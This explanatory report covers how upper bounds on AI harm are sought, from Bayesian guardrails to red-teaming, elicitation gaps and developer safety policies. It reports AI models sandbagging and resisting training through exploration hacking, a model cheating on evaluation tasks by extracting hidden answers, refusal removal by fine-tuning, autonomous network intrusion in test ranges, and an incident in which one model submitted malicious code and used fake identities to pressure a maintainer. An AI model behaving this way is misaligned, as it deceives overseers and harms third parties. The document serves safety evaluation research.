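The proof uses the reciprocal of the true explanation's posterior, which does not rise on average when that explanation generates the data. By Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once, the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ × P is at most δ. As long as the posterior does not fall below that threshold, the true explanation stays in the set, so the maximum over the set is at least as high as its prediction. The system can therefore check any number of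 times without the penalty that repeated checks impose on a Clopper–Pearson bound.

If A, B and C have equal priors of 1/3, 95% confidence requires a cut-off just below 0.0167. This excludes C, so the bound is 2%. For 99% confidence, the cut-off must be below 0.0033, which includes C again and raises the bound to 50%.

### If the truth is missing or has a tiny prior

Both guarantees fail if the true explanation has a prior of zero. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a system that considers only two biased coins, one favouring heads and the other tails by the same amount. The posterior swings between them forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each. With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the explanations that predict the observations best, but these may still be wrong about harm. If they all assign an action zero probability of harm, the reported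 bound is zero even if the action is harmful.

A very small prior causes the opposite problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a research plan for a "Scientist AI" that predicts and explains but has no goals, proposes a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to write down an explanation. If the true explanation takes 1,000 bits, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and 95% confidence requires a cut-off below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. A rival explanation could copy the true one and add, in 100 more bits, that one untried action is catastrophic. Both predict the same data until somebody takes that action, so no earlier observation can count against the rival. Even when the true explanation's posterior is close to 1, the rival's is about 10⁻³⁰, far above the cut-off. The system would therefore have to report a near-certain catastrophe for practically any new action, which makes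 the bound vacuous.

Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would provide evidence against the pessimistic rival hypotheses about the demonstrated actions.

### The exploding bandit

The paper's experiment uses a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Each of the ten options has a random subset of ten possible features. An unknown subset of the features earns reward, and an option's reward is the number of those features it has, plus random noise. The 1,024 possible subsets are the explanations, with equal priors. Each episode lasts up to 25 steps, but if a reward exceeds a set threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety.

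The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with several guardrails and several limits on the acceptable risk per action.

- A guardrail that knew the true explanation almost eliminated explosions when the limit was strict. With a limit of 10% it allowed many, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each cause an explosion 93% of the time.
- The average over the posterior also prevented explosions at strict limits and allowed many at looser ones.
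- The cautious maximum with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1 it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the average.
- The rule for independent data was about as conservative as the cautious maximum with a low α, although its assumptions did not hold here.

The theorem guarantees that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, so 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. In practice, the bound held far more often than guaranteed at larger α, but mostly for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate at these larger values was usually too low.

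The cautious maximum was therefore most useful at settings where the theorem gives no guarantee. The experiment also did not test the two hardest requirements, because the set included the true explanation by construction and 1,024 explanations are few enough to calculate the posterior exactly.

### When an approximation drops an explanation

An exact posterior is infeasible to compute for realistic sets of explanations. A common substitute is variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution q by maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO). However, q tends to leave out rare possibilities, as do proposal distributions for harmful outputs.

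Suppose q can give probability to only two of the three explanations. Dropping A gives a divergence of 2.3, dropping B gives 0.094 and dropping C gives 0.010, so the best fit drops C and gives A and B probabilities of about 0.909 and 0.091. This approximation is nearly perfect by the measure used in training, but it lowers the average risk from 0.0077 to 0.0027, and the cautious maximum can no longer exceed 0.02 at any cut-off. If C is true, the reported upper bound is 25 times too low.

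One remedy is to reverse the divergence. *IV-ICL* (2026), a method for bounding causal effects, trains a network on simulated data sets for which the true answer is known, and minimises the divergence from the true posterior to q. That divergence is infinite if q gives zero probability to something possible, so q must give every possibility some probability. However, q can still give a possibility too little. If q gives C a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the divergence is only 0.014, and C still drops out of the set at a cut-off of 0.005.

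*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* relies on networks that learn to generate explanations in proportion to their posterior probability. The plan is to reduce the remaining error with more computing power and to estimate it with confidence intervals. Even a perfect generator would miss C in 37% of runs of 100 draws, and would almost never produce an explanation with a posterior of 10⁻³⁰. The 2024 paper therefore suggests searching directly for explanations that are both plausible and pessimistic. Like a search for harmful outputs, this gives only a lower bound. The guarantee requires the cautious maximum itself, and the search may find only a value below it.

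Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most developed answer so far in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their guardrail uses the average over the posterior, with a safety margin, instead of the cautious maximum. If the network's estimate is within d of the exact average, adding d to the estimate gives a valid upper bound on that average. In the example, d would have to be at least 0.005. They leave measuring this error for a network with limited computing power to future work, and they warn that a trained network may be overconfident on rare queries. They also define safety relative to the posterior, so the margin corrects for the approximation error but offers no protection if C is true and the real risk is 50%.

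The paper also proves that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply such a share. The paper argues that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates. In its hypothetical example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which requires 10,000 mistaken "safe" verdicts. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

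The theorem doesn't assume independence. That assumption would be unjustified, because omitting a single explanation lowers the risk estimate for every action that only that explanation predicts to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither factor can be computed directly in practice, and that experiments can refute the claim that R_shell is small but cannot certify it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

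The Bayesian guardrail is part of a wider programme, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines by three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues base their case on the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers needed a deeper theory to bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The researchers want developers of highly capable AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants.

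"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by the safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the amount left unchecked after a finite time is known. A Bayesian guardrail whose approximation improves with computing power, but by an unknown amount, is closer to level 6.

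### Who verifies the world model?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the programme's founding paper was drafted. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that even with a world model and a specification, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather spend the effort on analysing threats directly. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the 2024 theorems, makes the same objection to the non-zero prior. To confirm that the set contains a true explanation, someone would have to confirm that the system understands the world well enough to predict harm, which is what the guarantee was meant to establish.

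Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. A verifier can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proof of safety within the model implies safety in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is only 37%. Bounding the probability of harm at one in a million over the same number of steps would require ε of about one in a billion, and someone would have to justify that figure.

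Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model need not be exact. It can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value, and a proof that covers the whole range also covers the actual value. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds calls the hope of ranges that are both correct and narrow enough to be useful "risible", and another critic asks what such a range would look like for human psychology. Nobody in the exchange gives an example. A range wide enough to include every reaction a person might have to a persuasive AI would probably include harmful ones, which would make the bound vacuous.

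Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to build proofs. A reply to the post points out that the basic laws governing everyday matter are known, and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Knowing the basic laws helps less than designing for verifiability because, as Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not provide.

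The best example of designing around the difficulty is from Steve Omohundro, another co-author, who describes a DNA synthesiser that would refuse every sequence a biosafety board has not approved. The proof then only has to show that the machine obeys the list of approved sequences, and the board's judgement replaces a model of human biology. This works for narrow equipment, but it is little help with a general assistant, because nobody can list all its useful answers in advance.

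### Who defines harm?

Defining harm raises a similar difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harmful advice" has no clear boundary, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises against it. They propose using several definitions, or a probability distribution over them. In the Bayesian version, each reading of an ordinary-language rule becomes part of an explanation, and a cautious system blocks an action if any plausible reading counts it as harmful. The intended reading must also have a non-zero prior.

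Data may also fail to distinguish between two readings of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare "harm has occurred" with "the system has recorded harm". As long as the records are accurate, both predict the same observations, so their relative probabilities do not change. If an agent tampers with the records, the wrong reading becomes more probable. With a low enough cut-off, both readings stay in the set until the first failure. The guardrail can then block the first act of tampering if the true explanation counts tampering as harm.

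The 2026 paper leaves people to choose the definition of harm. It says that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, and argues that its guardrail can work with an imperfect one. The bound would then apply to the harm the designers specified, which may not include harm they did not anticipate.

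## What red-teaming and capability elicitation can bound

Bayesian guardrails for realistic systems are still a research goal. Developers deciding now whether a model is too dangerous to release rely mostly on red-teaming, in which people try to make the model cause harm or show that it could. A capability evaluation does the same with a fixed set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice network or finding the error in a laboratory protocol. In both cases, testers choose the prompts, tools and computing budget, and record the best result they can get.

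That result is a lower bound. Let s(m) be the model's success rate at a task under method m, where a method includes the prompts, tools, further training and budget. If T is the set of methods that the testers have tried, then

highest s(m) in T ≤ highest s(m) over all possible methods.

Red-teaming and capability elicitation give a lower bound on a model's ability at a task, which is the best performance found so far. A better method raises this lower bound, and a failed one leaves it unchanged. The same is true of automated searches, such as Transluce's search for harmful prompts with PRBO. An upper bound on hazardous capability has to limit the model's full ability, and the difference between that ability and the best performance found so far is the elicitation gap. Nobody can measure this gap directly, because full ability includes what the model could do with methods that nobody has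 invented yet.

Even the lower bound depends on what testers count as success. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handles software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If testers count such runs as successes, the lower bound may be false for real tasks, which have no hidden answer. If they detect all such runs and count them as failures, the bound is valid but may be much too low. METR found that its measurement depended heavily on this choice.

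### The argument against an upper bound

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, and new training, tools or ways of interacting with the model may let it succeed at tasks it previously failed.

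On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw. Another team then gave it a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The same model exploited 71% of the flaws in one attempt each, and all of them when allowed several. An upper bound of, say, 20% on the model's ability, based on the original test, would have been wrong, although the model itself had not changed.

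The strongest reply to Barnett and Thiergart's argument is that if the danger is misuse by people, testers need to bound only what attackers could get out of the model, which may be less than its full ability. Suppose that for every method open to an attacker, the testers have tried one that works at least as well. If the testers fail, the attackers will fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think that current evaluations fall well short of this standard. They do not apply the argument to a misaligned AI acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had found.

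The reply depends on four assumptions:

1. The testers put in at least as much effort as any attacker will.
2. No later tool or technique makes the model more capable.
3. The model does not underperform on purpose.
4. The test tasks are easier than causing the real harm.

### Matching the attacker's effort

Equal effort turns out to be too little. Suppose testers make n independent attempts with one method and all of them fail. The 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound p_U on the chance of success per attempt satisfies (1 − p_U)ⁿ = 0.05. An attacker who makes n attempts with the same method then succeeds at least once with a probability of up to

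1 − (1 − p_U)ⁿ = 0.95.

After 1,000 failed attempts, testers can only conclude that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 95% chance of success. To lower that bound to 5%, they need about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker. If there are many attackers and one success would be a disaster, they need about 58 times as many attempts as all the attackers combined.

Testers can't usually outnumber attackers like this, so they look for other advantages, such as removing the model's refusals or training it for the dangerous task. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did both to gpt-oss before OpenAI released its weights. Once weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them, and anyone with the skill can retrain the model.

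The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect harmful training data, and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate the attack, they used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods:

- They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities.
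- For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. The training data included laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors.
- For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden piece of text to find.

On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the worst-case training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. It did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, despite training aimed at that skill. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat the company's o3 model by one point on one and did worse on the rest. On external tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

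The cybersecurity training had little effect. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every model tested scored zero in five simulated networks unless it received hints. Since OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss was also below that level, and the results contributed to the decision to release it.

This is much better evidence than a test of the released model, which scored zero on the threat questions only because it refused to answer them. But the conclusion depends on the earlier judgement about o3, and the researchers acknowledge that they may not have elicited the model's full capability. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker with a similar budget and better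 data might get further.

Testers have an even harder time matching states. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers don't know what a state's specialists can do, because that information is classified. They add that testers lose any advantage they gain from private access to a model if someone steals its weights.

A bound that assumes attackers can't retrain a closed model becomes less useful as open-weight models catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, and it has since measured narrower gaps in cybersecurity. The bound may still hold for the closed model, but within months attackers may be able to retrain an open-weight model that is just as capable.

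### Later tools and larger budgets

A model may also improve after the test because of things that testers could not have tried. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives the example of a model that uses models released later as tools. Testers can, however, vary the computing budget and see whether success is still rising when they stop.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models more tokens, let them compress their earlier work to make room for more, and allowed them to submit several answers. Larger token budgets substantially improved scores in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and other fields. Newer models reached higher performance at large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget can understate ability by more with each generation. Testers therefore cannot measure the elicitation gap on one model and add it to the next model's score.

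Some models gain almost nothing from a larger token budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a "Model E" that reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed tasks on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges. This suggested that it needed more tokens, but a much larger budget hardly raised its success rate. Such a result suggests that even larger budgets would add little with the same tools, but it doesn't rule out gains from a new scaffold, like the one that took GPT-4 Turbo from 5% to 71%.

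Some researchers have fitted formulas to the relation between success and effort. Wallace and colleagues used

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α describes how much is gained by retrying. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. From their fit, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. They remark that so many attempts might be feasible for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter one who has to stay hidden on a live system.

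They call the estimate naive, and such extrapolations are very sensitive to α. With p at 5%, reaching 75% takes 27 attempts if α is 1, 39 if it is 0.9 and about 730 if it is 0.5. The formula also assumes that success approaches 100% with enough attempts. If 30% of the challenges are beyond the model, the success rate levels off at 70% and no number of attempts will reach 75%. If attackers develop better tools, p rises and they need far fewer attempts.

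Success also often rises log-linearly, by a fixed amount each time the token budget is multiplied by ten. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) measured success with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On easy tasks, the newer models' success rates stayed close to this trend until they reached 100%. On harder tasks, success levelled off below the trend, largely because the test environments crashed, so the result does not show whether the models had reached their limit.

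Spending is also a poor measure for comparing effort across models and benchmarks. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with spending. But on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with roughly a tenth of the tokens DeepSeek's models used. A curve fitted to one model or benchmark may therefore be wrong for another.

Even a reliable curve of success against budget would be least useful for a task the model has never completed, which is where an upper bound matters most. Every measured point is then zero, and many curves fit those points equally well, including one that stays at zero forever and one that rises steeply just beyond the largest budget the testers tried.

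### Models that hide their abilities

If a model fails a test on purpose, the failure is not evidence that it lacks the ability being tested. Researchers call deliberate failure sandbagging and study it mainly in models they have trained to do it.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to work out which ones. The blue team examined the models' answers and internal activations and tried further training, but could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. Better prompts didn't reliably recover the hidden abilities, but further training recovered them every time and needed only a single correct demonstration of the task.

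Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, showed that reinforcement learning can fail to restore a model's abilities. They fine-tuned models to follow specific strategies for underperforming. The models then resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks, while performing as well as before on related ones.

The two results are compatible. A demonstration shows the model what a correct answer looks like, but reinforcement learning only makes the model's own successes more frequent. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. If a capable model makes a genuine attempt once in a million runs, 10,000 training runs have a 99% chance of containing no success. Testers would then see no improvement, just as they would with a model that lacks the ability.

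Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models, without being trained to do so, sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. They did so more often when they picked up that information from their surroundings. This doesn't show that they would carry out the strategy or succeed at it.

Demonstrations are the better remedy, but someone has to be able to provide them. As Barnett and Thiergart argue, testers can't demonstrate how to find a kind of security flaw that no human has discovered. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning when testing gpt-oss, so in principle their results could have understated its capabilities if it avoided exploring. For hacking, they also trained it on a stronger model's successful solutions, but its performance did not improve. That is some evidence that gpt-oss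 was not holding back on hacking, but they report no similar check for biology.

### A limit that lapsed in 2026

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the test was easier than causing the real harm, and human judgements of difficulty can be a poor guide to what is hard for a model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, gives results on real software and hardware that experts had graded by difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any in the top grade, Elite. But both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so failure at one grade does not guarantee failure at the grade above.

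AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, shows how quickly a limit based on models' failures can go out of date. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a model can find and exploit a way into a company network that experts have reviewed for security and that has no deliberately planted weaknesses. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. Each model started on an attack machine with network access but no login details, and was told only to gain administrator control of the research systems.

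AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The last column below gives the 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the chance of success per run.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost | Success rate at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | 0% |

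The models began with more access than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI treats this as equivalent to starting with a foothold in the network. The lower bounds in the table therefore apply to attacks that start from a foothold, and AISI plans to test attacks with and without one separately.

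The test was also easier than a real attack in other ways. Nobody was watching the network or responding to intrusions, one set of Windows protections was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. These advantages make the Astra models' success weaker evidence about real attacks, but they make GPT-5.6 Sol's failure more informative because it failed even with them.

However, some features made the network harder to break into than a typical company's. It was small and carefully hardened, with no cloud services, old equipment or real users who might make mistakes, and the models had no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore fail here and still be able to break into an ordinary business. AISI also notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even if it had failed in 12 runs out of 12, the 95% upper bound on its success rate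 would be 22% per run, and that bound would apply only to the same setup and budget.

That bound still holds for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. But by the time AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the bound on December 1, some available AI models could already exceed it on such a network. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer, as its chief executive acknowledged in a post quoted by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI calls the new results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve on them.

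### Safety margins

Developers can allow for such surprises by setting the test threshold below the dangerous level. For example, if the danger begins when a model can complete a whole attack alone, they might act as soon as it can complete half of one. The distance between the two levels is called a safety margin or safety buffer, and several company safety policies rely on one.

Barnett and Thiergart describe how a margin can fail. The margin may be smaller than expected, so that a new model passes the dangerous level before the next scheduled test. The warning sign may also never appear, or appear at the same time as the dangerous ability, for instance if one improvement in training produces both. In that case, testing more often would not help.

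A margin has to cover both the progress of new models before the next test and whatever attackers gain from better elicitation. If ability can grow by a factor of g between tests, and better elicitation can multiply it by e, the threshold should satisfy

threshold ≤ dangerous level / (g × e).

AISI's research on time horizons gives some idea of g. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, AISI revised this to 4.7 months for 80% reliability, and newer models have since exceeded that trend too.

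Suppose the dangerous level is a 40-hour task and developers test every six months. With a doubling time of 8 months, g is about 1.7 and the threshold should be 24 hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, g is 2.4 and the threshold drops to about 17 hours. Developers who had relied on the older 8-month estimate could have approved a model just below 24 hours, and its successors would have passed 40 hours about three and a half months later, before the next test.

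The factor e is harder to estimate. If better tools could triple the time horizon, the 17-hour threshold would fall to less than 6 hours, but nobody knows whether e is three. AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens for its estimates, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. A time horizon measured with the smaller budget may therefore be well below what an attacker could already achieve.

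The choice of scale also matters, because success at a long attack can rise suddenly. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of them on average, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. If the 32 steps were independent, a model with a 90% chance of success at each would finish 3% of the time. It would finish 19% of the time at 95% per step and 72% of the time at 99%. A small improvement may therefore be enough for a model that almost never completes an attack to start doing so regularly, and a threshold based on individual steps would give more warning than one based on complete attacks.

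A developer could justify a value of e by retesting older models with each new generation of tools and recording how much they gain. If none of 59 models gained more than a factor of three, the Clopper–Pearson bound would imply with 95% confidence that at most 5% of models do. But the 59 must be a random sample of the models that the margin is meant to cover, and newer models have been gaining more from larger budgets. Without a justified margin, a developer may be able to say only what OpenAI said of Astra before its release, that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability.

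## How developers and regulators decide that a hazard is low enough

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind release models without a certified upper bound on the harm the models could cause. Each company instead defines a level of capability at which a model would become dangerous, then tests its models and judges whether they have reached that level. If the company can't rule out that a model has reached it, the company usually adds safeguards and releases the model.

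### How three companies word the finding

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model with ordinary protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds, but it did not specify how far. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and provides for published risk reports, with rules for outside review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewritten policy makes flexibility its basic principle and that it broke promises people had relied on.

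Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main claims as degrees of likelihood. It rates strong covert capabilities in models as "unlikely", and unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive as "very unlikely". Four arguments support the second claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training Anthropic actually used, and the results of alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

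The combined strength of the four arguments depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose the odds of misalignment start at 1 to 1, and each argument alone would reduce them to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If the arguments are independent, the combined odds are 1 to 256, or about 0.4%. But if all four assume that models behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test, the probability may stay near 20%. The report lists this among its limitations, since models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

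OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" for models that could open new ones. The 2025 version defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model crosses an "indicative threshold" on automated tests, OpenAI studies it more closely, and an internal safety group advises the company's leaders on the rating.

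In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind calls the danger thresholds "critical capability levels" and uses a lower alert threshold as an early warning, which adds another safety margin. Two months later, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

### Two thresholds that developers could not rule out

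On 22 May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4. They strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help with such weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model but could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 crossed the threshold.

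Part of Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4 was a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon. According to the model's system card (the document on testing that a developer publishes with a model), participants averaged 25% without the model and 63% with it, which is 2.53 times as high. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant added risk. The measured ratio was acceptable, but each score had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold, which was right because the measured ratio was an estimate and not an upper bound.

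The decision meant that Anthropic had to show that its safeguards were adequate, and it had just narrowed their scope. Its log of policy changes shows that on 14 May, eight days before the activation, it amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to withstand. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

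OpenAI's case moved faster. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. It released the model less than four weeks after the announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra meets the threshold. Given suitable tools, the model can find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks that use them, without step-by-step human guidance.

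The 2025 version of the framework called for OpenAI to stop developing any Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level, but set no maximum probability of harm for those safeguards to meet. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the new measures for Astra included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of its tool use. OpenAI also planned to limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers at first.

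Once a developer accepts that a model has a dangerous capability, it needs an upper bound on the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards or that the model does harm unprompted. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a cyber range result that is evidence for the Critical rating. The result provides no such bound, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had switched the cyber safeguards off.

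### The inability argument, step by step

Developers can set out their reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of argument. In an inability argument, developers claim that the AI could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. A control argument relies on safeguards, a trustworthiness argument relies on the AI's good behaviour, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI advisers that people have reason to trust.

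Whichever argument they use, developers first define the system and the decision they need to make, such as whether to release it. They specify the unacceptable outcomes and justify their assumptions about how people will use the system. Then they divide the system into parts and assess the risk from each part alone and from the parts acting together.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks, in a project with the UK institute. In simplified form, the developer

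1. lists the ways in which the model could contribute to a serious attack,
2. chooses test tasks that a model would have to manage if it could contribute in any of those ways,
3. tests the model with tools, prompts and budgets that bring out everything an attacker could get from it,
4. shows that the results are below the level of concern.

If all four steps hold, then for each kind of attack

ability in a real attack ≤ ability on the test task ≤ measured score + elicitation gap < level of concern.

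Step 3 contains the upper-bound claim. A measured score becomes an upper bound on ability only when someone adds a justified limit on the elicitation gap. For a model that scores 20% when the level of concern is 50%, the argument holds if better elicitation would add less than 30 percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo gained 66 points from a new scaffold, so a limit of 30 would need strong support.

Step 1 may also leave out a kind of attack, and step 2 may use a task that is harder than the real attack. The chance that at least one step is wrong is at most the sum of the steps' separate chances of error, so four steps with a 5% chance each leave up to a 20% chance that the argument fails. A safety case shows reviewers these weak points so they can ask for evidence on each one, but it does not supply the missing limit on elicitation.

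### What happened outside the planned test

In July 2026, an AISI test of hacking ability revealed a hazard it was not designed to measure. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5.

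In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The test did not reflect normal use, but AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe. In a separate assessment of other incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier system cards had described only milder forms of such behaviour.

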